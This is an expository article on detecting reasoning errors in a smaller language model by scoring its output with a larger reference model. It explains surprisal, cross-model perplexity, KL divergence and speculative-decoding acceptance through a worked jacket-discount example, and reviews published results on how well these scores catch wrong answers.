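# Checking a Smaller Model's Reasoning Against a Larger Model, and the Risks of Treating the Larger Model as Ground Truth

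## What is reasoning drift, and why look for it with a stronger model?

Reasoning drift occurs when a language model, working through a problem in writing, departs from the reasoning that supports the right answer and continues without correcting itself. One way to look for it is to compare the model's reasoning with that of a larger or stronger model, called the reference model, and treat a large difference as a sign that the smaller model has gone wrong. This method needs no answer key, so it also works on questions whose answers nobody has checked. However, it depends on the reference model being reliable, and sometimes it isn't.

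### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the prefix, meaning the question plus whatever part of the answer already exists, and computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{w} \exp(z_w)}$$

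The result is a probability distribution, which gives each token a positive number so that all the numbers add up to 1. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats the step. This loop never erases a token, so even if a model writes "wait, that is wrong" and corrects itself, the mistake stays in the prefix and can influence every later token.

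The model's layers turn the prefix into the distribution. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, which also carries information from the text before it. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) looks for one model's errors in another model's hidden states. It relies on the fact that even a classifier that reads one token's hidden state at a time can use information from the earlier text.

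A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) points out that models write these steps mainly because doing so improves their performance. Another model can also read the steps, but they may not match the computation that produced the answer, so reviewing them checks the written argument, not necessarily that computation.

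One model's output can also train another. The model that supplies the training signal is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. These terms apply only to training. A reference model that scores a finished answer is not a teacher, because scoring does not change the smaller model.

Suppose a jacket costs 80, the shop takes 15% off, and delivery costs 5. The discount is 12, so the correct total is 80 − 12 + 5 = 73. The smaller model writes that 15% of 80 is 16, subtracts to get 64, and adds 5 to get 69. Only the first step contains a mistake. The later steps are correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so someone who started reading at "80 − 16" would find no error.

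### Senses of "drift"

Researchers use the word for several different things. The most exact definition comes from Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, a paper on models that keep reasoning after they should have finished. Suppose a trace, meaning the full written record of a model's reasoning, commits to a series of candidate answers $\hat{a}_1, \ldots, \hat{a}_K$ on the way to its end, and let $a^*$ be the right answer. The trace shows answer drift if

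$$\hat{a}_K \neq a^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{a}_i = a^* \ \text{for some } i < K.$$

In words, the model had the right answer and then abandoned it. The jacket solution doesn't count, because it never arrives at 73. It would count if the model had written "the total is 73", wondered whether the discount also covers delivery, and finished at 72.25. Lee and colleagues find the candidates by searching the text for phrases such as "the answer is". The definition requires the right answer, $a^*$, so it can be applied to training problems, where that answer is known, but not directly to a live question.

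*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025) describes something similar in fact-checking and calls it "reasoning drift", where a model backtracks from an accurate line of reasoning because it misreads the evidence. In the paper's example, a model checks the claim that remittances to Kenya passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gives the figure in shillings and another gives roughly the same sum in dollars, and the model concludes that the sources conflict. The paper reports this kind of failure in about 34% of the claims in QuanTemp, a collection of real-world numerical claims.

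Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, use the same term for a model that gets locked into a flawed pattern of reasoning. The jacket solution is an example, since every step after the false number depends on it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured when such failures begin. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and cut them into segments. A much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, marked each segment as valid or invalid, and people checked the marks. Over 85% of the switches from valid to invalid fell within the first 30% of the trace. The reasoning after the switch was often long and consistent with the false premise.

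Zhu and colleagues then went back to the last valid segment before each failure and let the model continue from there several times. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. So the model could solve these problems but made an error along the way, which is a good reason to find where the error occurred.

Reasoning drift can also mean that the smaller model departs from a reference model's path by writing something the reference would not have written or gave little probability to. This can be measured without knowing the right answer, so a departure can't by itself define an error. If the smaller model had taken 85% of 80 to get 68 and then added 5, it would have departed from a reference that subtracts 12 from 80, but it would still have reached 73.

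Even a plainly false step isn't necessarily drift, because a model may try an approach, make a mistake and abandon it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a trace depend on one another, found that most erroneous steps never served as a premise for the final answer.

Reasoning drift is different from disposition drift, which Kaplan (2026) defines in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* as a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) or an update. Kaplan compares two versions of one model over many questions and pays little attention to any single chain of reasoning.

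From here on, reasoning drift means a point in a chain of reasoning where the model stops following a path that supports the right answer. Drift can happen when the model abandons a right answer or gets locked into a wrong pattern. A departure from a reference model's reasoning is evidence that drift may have happened.

### Why final answers are not enough

The easiest check is to look only at the final answer. This would catch the wrong answer of 69 in the jacket problem, but it would miss a solution whose errors cancel. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example with the same percentage. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. It should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16, but 12 is the correct answer. The same two errors in the jacket problem would lead to the correct answer of 73.

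Advani measured how often models reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. The study used 10,734 traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). Each model was tested with four kinds of prompt: a plain prompt, one that included the relevant context, one that asked for self-critique and one that asked the model to verify each step. Judge models, which are language models asked to grade another model's work, scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. Among traces with a right final answer, 50% were flawed for Mistral-7B, 55% for Llama-3-8B and 69% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

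The size of these numbers is open to doubt. The main text and the supplement give different judge models, scoring scales and token-sampling methods for the small models. The supplement's prompt has the judge check whether the supplied context fully supports a step, and a true step can fail that test. The cut-off is also rough, since a single worthless step fails a four-step trace (0.75) but not a ten-step trace (0.9).

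For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics look for the earliest wrong step in solutions from Qwen and Llama models, including versions of two of the three models Advani tested.

| Study | Questions | Who marked the steps | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | GSM8K | judge models | 44–63%, by model |
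| Advani | ARC | judge models | 46–61%, by model |
| Advani | HotpotQA | judge models | 59–84%, by model |
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K | human experts | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | MATH (competition problems) | human experts | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OlympiadBench | human experts | 32.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | human experts | 51.8% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, physics | physicists and models, then one author | 15.6% |

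The two studies' figures for GSM8K differ by more than a factor of ten. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because the annotators could not agree, which may have removed borderline cases. But even if that rate held for GSM8K and every discarded solution was flawed, the share of flawed solutions would be only about a third. Advani's figure for school arithmetic is probably several times too high.

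Reasoning drift is real, and in the human-marked mathematics it increases with difficulty. It also occurs in large models. Yeadon and colleagues studied solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 24 of the 154 right answers contained a reasoning error.

### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

Without an answer key, the obvious check is the model's own probabilities. A common measure is entropy, $H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many. Entropy gives some indication of errors. Zhu and colleagues saw it spike where reasoning went wrong and stay higher in the invalid segments that followed.

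A model's own entropy doesn't reveal confident errors. If the smaller model gives 95% probability to "16" in the jacket problem, entropy at that point is low even though the discount is wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared own entropy with a score built from a second model's surprise at the same answers. It used AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, own entropy averaged 0.59 and the second model's score averaged 0.73. However, own entropy was slightly better on trivia questions without a supporting passage, at 0.78 against 0.75.

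A model can also give a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then put them in differently worded prompts. Some of the answers became wrong, and they report rates of 9% to 43% for wrong answers given with high certainty even though the model had the right answer available. A high probability for an answer under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would answer under another.

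A second model can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the first model's confidence no longer does. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) pooled several datasets and examined the 5% of answers about which a model appeared most certain. Disagreement with other models was still significantly higher for the wrong answers in that group than for the right ones.

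None of this requires the second model to be stronger, and the models in that last study were of similar size. Gorbett and Jana found that on MMLU the gap in ability between the two models made no measurable difference, and that models of equal size from different developers did very well. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, detection improved as the gap widened (a correlation of 0.63). Their explanation is that a model of similar ability may lack the same facts. The case for a stronger reference is strongest when the smaller model fails because it lacks knowledge or ability.

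### Ground truth, reference standards and what a comparison assumes

Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of either model. In the jacket example, arithmetic provides it. A reference standard is whatever a study uses in place of ground truth, and even a published answer key is only a reference standard. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The answer key for another question, on metal fatigue, assumed 10 million load cycles, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason soundly and still be marked wrong.

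Standards for judging individual steps are even less reliable. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label most of the solutions and, separately, had two language models label all of them through debate. The two sets of labels agreed in 95.6% of cases on whether the final answer was right, and in 79.3% on whether the trace contained an error. When both sets marked a first wrong step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. Some of the evidence about drift also relies on a stronger model as the standard. Gemini 3 Pro marked the segments for Zhu and colleagues, and judge models produced all of Advani's rates.

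For a difference between two models to point to a mistake by the smaller one, four things have to be true.

- The reference model is right more often than the smaller one on the kind of question at hand. Gorbett and Jana list this among the limits of their method. In one pair of models whose accuracy differed by a single percentage point, the second model's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing.
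- The reference model's errors are not the smaller model's errors. If both would write that 15% of 80 is 16, they agree on 69 and the comparison finds nothing.
- The reference model stays reliable on text that the smaller model wrote. With "15% of 80 is 16" already in the prefix, 64 is the natural next result, and a reference that continues from there may find nothing surprising in the rest.
- A difference indicates an error, and not another wording or another valid route. Gorbett and Jana note that their surprise score can penalise an unexpected phrasing of a correct answer, which produces a false alarm.

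## How is a smaller model's reasoning scored against a larger model?

The scoring method that takes the least computation is to run the smaller model's answer through the reference model. The smaller model first answers the question as usual. A program then joins the question and answer into one text and feeds it to the reference model. At each position in the answer, the reference model produces a probability distribution for the next token, and the program looks up the probability of the token the smaller model wrote. A formula turns these probabilities into a score, and a high score marks the answer as suspect.

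The reference model doesn't generate any text here, so it can process all of the existing text in one forward pass, meaning one run through the model's layers, and fetch its weights from memory only once. Generating text is slower. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) points out that producing a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes in a row, and that the time spent fetching weights from memory often limits the speed.

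### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

Let $x$ be the question, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ the tokens of the smaller model's answer, and $P_r$ the reference's distribution. The surprisal of the token at position $t$ is

$$s_t = -\log P_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11, and a token with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. Cross-model perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

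$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)$$

The lowest possible perplexity is 1. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the reference model assigned to the tokens is one half.

Cross-model entropy is the average entropy of the reference's distributions along the same answer:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} P_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})\log P_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

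Unlike surprisal, the entropy at a position doesn't depend on the token the smaller model chose there. That token affects entropy only at later positions, where it is part of the prefix.

The jacket problem shows how an error affects perplexity. The probabilities here are invented. Suppose the smaller model's solution is ten tokens long, and the reference assigns 0.01 to the wrong number "16", 0.05 to a harmless but unusual wording, and 0.9 to each of the other eight tokens. The average surprisal is (4.61 + 3.00 + 8 × 0.105) / 10 = 0.844, so the perplexity is $e^{0.844}$, or about 2.33. If the smaller model had written "12" and the reference had assigned that 0.9, the perplexity would have been 1.48. If the solution were a hundred tokens long, with the same two unlikely tokens and 0.9 for every other token, the perplexity would be about 1.20.

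| Length of solution | Perplexity with "16" | Perplexity with "12" | Highest surprisal with "16" | Highest surprisal with "12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 2.33 | 1.48 | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| 100 tokens | 1.20 | 1.14 | 4.61 | 3.00 |

In the long solution, the error hardly changes the perplexity. The short correct solution has a higher perplexity than the long wrong one, so it looks more suspect. A program that flagged every solution with a perplexity above 1.4 would flag both short solutions and neither of the long ones.

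One remedy is to use the highest surprisal instead of the average. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) does this with a model's own probabilities, scoring each reasoning step by its least probable token so that the likely tokens around a bad one don't offset it. But a single odd wording can then determine the score. If the reference had assigned the harmless wording a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05, that wording would have had a surprisal of 5.30, higher than the error's.

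*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested whether one model's token probabilities could be used to detect another model's factual errors. GPT-3 wrote 238 passages about people, human annotators rated the accuracy of all 1,908 sentences, and LLaMA-30B supplied the probabilities. LLaMA's average surprisal had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human ratings of inaccuracy. For the highest surprisal in each sentence, the correlation was −0.23, so passages with the most improbable tokens tended to be more accurate. The same two measures had correlations of 0.57 and 0.58 when calculated from GPT-3's own probabilities. Manakul and colleagues think this is because a model can assign low probabilities to ordinary tokens when the text is in a different style from its own. LLaMA was the less capable model, so this did not test a stronger reference, but a stronger model can also have a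 different style.

### Comparing whole distributions

Surprisal uses one number from each of the reference's distributions. If the smaller model's probabilities are available too, a program can compare the two distributions in full. Here are invented values for the point in the jacket problem just after "15% of 80 is":

| Next token | Smaller model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| "16" | 0.95 | 0.01 |
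| "12" | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| anything else | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The standard measure is KL divergence. With $P_s$ for the smaller model's distribution, it is

$$D(P_s \,\|\, P_r) = \sum_v P_s(v)\log\frac{P_s(v)}{P_r(v)}.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives $D(P_r \,\|\, P_s)$, which usually has a different value. If we treat "anything else" as a single token, $D(P_s \,\|\, P_r)$ is 4.18 and $D(P_r \,\|\, P_s)$ is 2.95. $D(P_s \,\|\, P_r)$ is large when the smaller model gives high probability to tokens that have almost none under the reference, such as "16". $D(P_r \,\|\, P_s)$ is large when the smaller model gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under the reference.

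The order of the two distributions matters most when the smaller model has made no error. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between "12" and "twelve", while the smaller model gives 0.99 to "12" and 0.01 to "twelve". Then $D(P_s \,\|\, P_r)$ is 0.64 and $D(P_r \,\|\, P_s)$ is 1.61, although the models differ only in how they write the number. In both examples, $D(P_s \,\|\, P_r)$ is better for finding errors.

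KL divergence and surprisal are closely related. If the smaller model draws its next token at random from $P_s$, the surprisal to expect is

$$-\sum_v P_s(v)\log P_r(v) = H(P_s) + D(P_s \,\|\, P_r),$$

where $H(P_s)$ is the smaller model's own entropy. In the jacket example this is 0.22 + 4.18 = 4.40. So surprisal can be high because the models differ or because the smaller model had many options. Take two identical models that both spread their probability evenly over ten good wordings. Whichever wording the smaller one picks, its surprisal is 2.30, and the KL divergence is 0.

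A cruder measure is top-k overlap, the share of tokens that appear in both models' lists of the $k$ most probable. It ignores the order of the tokens within the lists and the size of their probabilities. If the reference gives every other token a probability below 0.01, both models in the table have "12" and "16" as their top two, and the overlap for $k = 2$ is complete. For $k = 1$ it is zero, because the models rank different tokens first.

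All of these measures need both models' probabilities over the same vocabulary. Surprisal needs only the reference model's probabilities for the finished text, which the reference can split into its own tokens. It therefore works between models from different developers, and also when the smaller model's probabilities are hidden.

Some work uses KL divergence without a second model. *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's distributions over each reasoning step and measures how far each step's average lies from the next. Classifiers trained on these values predicted whether mathematical answers were right with an AUROC of up to 0.97, but the values contained little information about medical answers. Because this method compares a model only with itself, it can't show whether another model would have made different predictions.

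### The acceptance rule of speculative decoding

Engineers already compare small and large models token by token, for speed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one forward pass. *Fast Inference via Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (2025) notes that any two models will do as long as they share a vocabulary. The program accepts a drafted token $v$ with probability

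$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_r(v)}{P_s(v)}\right).$$

A token always passes if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model does. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from the distribution proportional to $\max(0, P_r(v) - P_s(v))$. In the jacket example, "16" passes with probability 0.01/0.95, or about 1%. If it fails, the replacement is "12" about 91% of the time. Counting both accepted and replacement tokens, the program writes "16" with probability 0.01 and "12" with probability 0.90, the same probabilities as the large model alone.

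To get the overall chance of acceptance at a position, add up each token's chance of being drafted and then accepted:

$$\sum_v P_s(v)\min\left(1, \frac{P_r(v)}{P_s(v)}\right) = \sum_v \min\big(P_s(v), P_r(v)\big) = 1 - \text{TV}(P_s, P_r)$$

TV is the total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_v |P_s(v) - P_r(v)|$. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common, and swapping the two distributions doesn't change it. In the jacket example, the smaller probability in each row adds up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the distance is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

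The rule guarantees that the output follows the large model's distribution, whether or not that model is right. A high acceptance rate doesn't require much ability. Leviathan and colleagues replaced the small model with a table that predicts each token from the previous one alone, and a large translation model still accepted about 20% of its tokens. Developers can also train directly for acceptance, which in *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) lengthened the average run of accepted tokens by 9.8% compared with a standard training objective. For models that always write their most probable token, a stricter version of the rule accepts a drafted token only if it is the large model's first choice, so it rejects even a synonym.

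Gorbett and Jana describe cross-model perplexity as the counterpart of this rule for a whole answer. The resemblance is loose because perplexity does not use the smaller model's probability. If both models give an unusual wording a probability of 0.05, the acceptance rule always accepts it, but its surprisal is still 3.00.

### How well the scores detect wrong answers

Gorbett and Jana published the main test of these scores in March 2026. They used seven models: Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion, Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion, and Mistral and OLMo-3 with 7 billion each. They paired some small models with large ones and others with models of similar size, then had one model in each pair score the other's answers on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. The benchmarks were MMLU, TriviaQA with and without a supporting passage, and GSM8K.

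The table gives mean AUROC for the pairs in which the reference was over five percentage points more accurate than the model it checked. Each benchmark has 12 to 15 such pairs.

| Method | Extra work | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's own entropy | none | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Smaller model's own perplexity | none | 0.601 | 0.681 | 0.701 | 0.533 |
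| Cross-model perplexity | one pass of the reference | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | one pass of the reference | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Asking the reference if the answer is right | one pass of the reference | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Comparing with the reference's own answer | the reference writes an answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | the smaller model writes ten answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

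Semantic entropy groups the ten answers by meaning and measures how much their meanings vary. The slightly lower MMLU average of 0.73 quoted earlier for cross-model perplexity also includes two pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy.

Cross-model perplexity does best on MMLU, but we can learn little about reasoning from that result because each MMLU answer in this study was a single letter. The perplexity was therefore just one divided by the probability the reference model gave that letter. Looking up that probability is almost the same as having the reference model answer the question, which explains why the two methods score nearly alike, at 0.749 and 0.756. Cross-model entropy depends only on the question here, since no part of the answer comes before the letter, so it can only measure how hard the question is for the reference model.

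Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) ranked GPT-4's answers to twelve sets of questions by how confident Llama 2 was in its own answers to the same questions. This worked slightly better than ranking them by the confidence GPT-4 stated in words, scoring 82.1% against 80.5%. The score is GPT-4's average accuracy as it answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those ranked most confident. Llama 2 was the weaker model and never saw GPT-4's answers. A reference model's score for an answer therefore probably depends partly on how hard the question is, rather than on whether that particular answer is wrong.

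GSM8K is the only benchmark where the models wrote out their reasoning, in up to 256 tokens. On it, cross-model perplexity averaged only 0.04 better than the smaller model's own entropy. The Gemma model lowers both averages because it got just 5% of the problems right, leaving almost no right answers to distinguish from wrong ones. Without its four pairs, the averages are about 0.66 for cross-model perplexity and 0.63 for entropy, still a small gain.

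Comparing final answers worked far better, with an AUROC of 0.898. The reference solves the problem without the smaller model's steps in its prefix, and two models rarely reach the same wrong number by chance. Because the answers either match or don't, the AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers that the comparison flags and the share of right answers that it doesn't flag. Both shares depend heavily on the reference's ability. The AUROC was between 0.916 and 0.985 with Qwen-7B as the reference, which solved 90% of the problems, but only 0.737 with Qwen-0.5B, which solved 24%.

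Perplexity didn't improve in the same way when the reference model was better at arithmetic. For Llama-1B's solutions, it scored 0.652 with Qwen-7B as the reference and 0.653 with the weaker Llama-8B, which solved only 61% of the problems.

Gorbett and Jana also computed perplexity over the final number only. Across eight pairs, this averaged 0.618, against 0.663 for the full solution, and it did better in two of the eight. Including the reasoning steps therefore helped a little on average. Finding reasoning drift would require surprisal to rise at the step where the reasoning goes wrong, and the study's figures can't show whether it does, because the study checked only whether the final answer was right.

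#### Asking the reference directly

The reference model can also be asked directly whether an answer is correct. Gorbett and Jana showed it the question and the proposed answer, and used the probability that it would reply "Yes" as the score. On MMLU and TriviaQA, this was close to guessing. On GSM8K, they report two different results. The method averages 0.603 over 15 pairs in the comparison of all methods, but 0.463, which is worse than guessing, in a separate experiment on eight of those pairs. The same eight pairs average 0.625 in the larger comparison, so it is unclear whether perplexity beats a direct question on arithmetic. The reference also had to answer without first working through the problem, so the result doesn't carry over to judge models that write out an assessment.

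#### When perplexity fails

The AUROC of 0.42 mentioned earlier came from Qwen-7B scoring Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA with a passage. Gorbett and Jana attribute it to the small difference in accuracy between the models and to their shared gaps in knowledge. Their tables suggest that something in how Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B phrase short answers also affects perplexity, whichever model supplies the probabilities. When Qwen-7B scored OLMo-7B's answers, the AUROC was also below chance, at 0.466, although Qwen-7B was 13 points more accurate. Perplexity was below chance even when each answering model scored its own text (0.30 for Mistral and 0.43 for OLMo), while the scores based on entropy ranged from 0.64 to 0.85.

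An answer's wording affects its perplexity. When Qwen-7B scored Llama-8B's trivia answers, the mean perplexity was about 46,000 on questions that only Llama got wrong. But it was still 97 on questions both models got right, which is very high for correct answers of at most eight tokens.

#### Does the reference have to be stronger?

A stronger reference helped a lot on TriviaQA with a passage, where pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 0.78 and pairs with a small gap averaged 0.59. On MMLU, the gap didn't matter, and the highest score, 0.896, came from Qwen-7B scoring OLMo-7B, a model of the same size. Gorbett and Jana conclude that on such questions the reference only needs to come from a different model family, because models from different families make different confident mistakes.

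The data support only part of this. A model of similar size from another family did about as well on MMLU as a much larger one, but the results show no advantage to using a different family. Qwen-0.5B and Llama-1B each had a large reference from their own family and one from the other. Across the four benchmarks, the same-family reference had the higher AUROC in all seven available comparisons, though in one by only 0.001. A shared style may make the token probabilities easier to interpret, which would fit the trouble *SelfCheckGPT* had with LLaMA.

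#### Using the score to choose a model

A score like this can also decide which questions to send on to the stronger model. Gorbett and Jana measure how well this works by the share of the accuracy gap that it closes. If the weaker model's accuracy is $a_w$, the stronger model's is $a_s$, and sending on a fraction $c$ of the questions gives accuracy $a(c)$, the share is

$$\text{PGR}(c) = \frac{a(c) - a_w}{a_s - a_w},$$

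and they average it over all values of $c$. Their paper gives 0 as the result for choosing questions at random, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Random choice gives $a(c) = a_w + c(a_s - a_w)$, so $\text{PGR}(c) = c$, and the average is 0.5. Their figures for cross-model perplexity, 0.803 on MMLU and 0.628 on GSM8K, look less impressive against that baseline. Own entropy reached 0.546 and 0.583. On GSM8K, then, neither score was much better than picking questions at random.

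### Comparing sampled answers across models

Since comparing answers works so well on arithmetic, it is natural to compare more than one answer from each model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* draws several answers from each model at random and uses a function $s(a, b)$ that is near 1 when two answers mean the same and near 0 when they don't. If $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are the answers of the model under test and $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ those of another model, the two basic quantities are

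$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,k} s(r_j, r_k), \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,k} s(r_j, q_k).$$

With several other models, the method averages $U_{\text{cross}}$ over them. The difference $U_{\text{cross}} - U_{\text{self}}$ is the disagreement between models that the first model's inconsistency doesn't explain. Suppose the smaller model always answers 69 to the jacket problem and the other model always answers 73. Then $U_{\text{self}}$ is 0, so the smaller model looks certain, but $U_{\text{cross}}$ is 1.

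The study used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and drew two answers from each. It compared $U_{\text{cross}}$ from these ten answers with $U_{\text{self}}$ from ten answers by one model, so both methods used the same number of samples. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA and by 0.13 on translation from German. The gain on GSM8K was small. After the 20% of answers with the highest $U_{\text{cross}}$ were discarded, 54.2% of the rest were correct, compared with 54.8% when $U_{\text{self}}$ was used instead.

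That result is surprising because Gorbett and Jana got 0.898 on the same benchmark. One likely reason is that Gorbett and Jana checked whether the final answers matched, whereas the sampling study measured the similarity of whole responses, and two correct solutions can differ a good deal in wording and method. Several of Gorbett and Jana's reference models were also much better at arithmetic than the models they checked, while the sampling study deliberately chose models of similar ability. For reasoning problems with a definite answer, it seems better to compare only the final answers.

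Sampling from a large reference is expensive. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, draw ten answers from each model and estimate the added computation, relative to sampling from the smaller model alone, as

$$\frac{p\,N_r}{N_s},$$

where $N_r$ and $N_s$ are the two models' parameter counts and $p$ is the fraction of questions that go to the reference. A reference with 70 billion parameters that checks every answer of a 7-billion-parameter model adds ten times the original cost.

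To consult the reference model less often, Xue and colleagues use it only when the smaller model's answers are moderately inconsistent. Otherwise, the method accepts answers that nearly all agree and rejects those that vary widely. They tested 20 pairs of models on three sets of factual questions. With Llama-3-70B as the reference, consulting it on every question raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Keeping 95% of that gain required consulting it on 72% to 86.5% of the questions. Weaker references also helped, but worked best when the method used them on only some of the questions.

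The shortcut misses errors that the smaller model makes consistently. If the model wrongly answers 69 ten times out of ten, the method accepts the answer without checking it against the reference. Catching such confident mistakes requires sending the consistent answers to the reference.

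## When the two models differ, is the smaller one wrong?

When the two models differ, the smaller one is often not wrong. The models may have chosen different wording, or the smaller one may have started on another route to the right answer. Engineers who combine small and large models to save computation need to distinguish these differences from errors, because each unnecessary correction by the large model wastes time. Much of the evidence on how often a difference matters therefore comes from research on making models faster.

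### Neutral and path-changing differences

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and sorts the positions in a text into three classes. At an identical position, both models have the same first choice for the next token. At a neutral position, the first choices differ but the reasoning does not, as with "let's" and "let us". At a divergent position, the smaller model's choice changes the meaning, logic or conclusion of the sentence.

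They separated neutral from divergent differences with a continue-and-verify procedure:

1. The large model answers a question, always writing its most probable token.
2. The small model reads this answer and predicts the next token at every position. If its first choice matches the large model's, the position is identical.
3. If the choices differ, a program inserts the small model's token, and the large model continues from there to the end of the sentence.
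4. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the new sentence with the original one and labels the difference neutral or divergent.

The large model finishes both sentences, so any change in meaning comes from the one inserted token. In the jacket problem, inserting "16" after "15% of 80 is" would make the discount wrong, and the judge should label the sentence divergent. Inserting "equal to" would be neutral.

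Fu and colleagues applied the procedure to 7.6 million tokens:

| Type of question | Identical | Neutral | Divergent | Divergent share of all differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 93.2% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Code | 89.7% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 46% |
| Question answering | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 48% |
| All | 89.2% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 46% |

More than half of the differences were therefore harmless, and not all of the other 46% were errors. The judge's instructions give an example of a divergent pair in which one sentence starts to solve a problem with integration by parts and the other with substitution, and either method might work. "Divergent" means that the small model's reasoning departed from the large model's, whether or not it was worse.

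These shares also come from text that the large model wrote. They measure how often the small model would have departed from that text, whereas a checker has to read text that the small model wrote.

The distinction between divergent and neutral differences still matters in practice. Fu and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the small model's outputs, when that model's next token would be divergent, and had the large model write those tokens instead. The combination solved 55% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the large model writing 12.4% of the tokens. The large model alone solved 57% and the small one 12%. When they retrained the network to flag every difference, accuracy fell to 40%, even though the large model wrote more of the tokens (14.4%). The network probably used up many of its corrections on wording and missed more of the differences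 that mattered, so the drop doesn't mean that replacing a neutral token does harm.

### How concentrated the differences are

Counting how often the models' first choices differ doesn't measure how strongly the models differ. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran a stronger and a weaker model on the stronger one's solutions and measured the KL divergence $D(P_r \,\|\, P_s)$ at each token. The divergence was below 0.1 for about 60% of tokens and above 0.4 for about 20%. It averaged 1.99 where the models' first choices differed and 0.166 where they matched.

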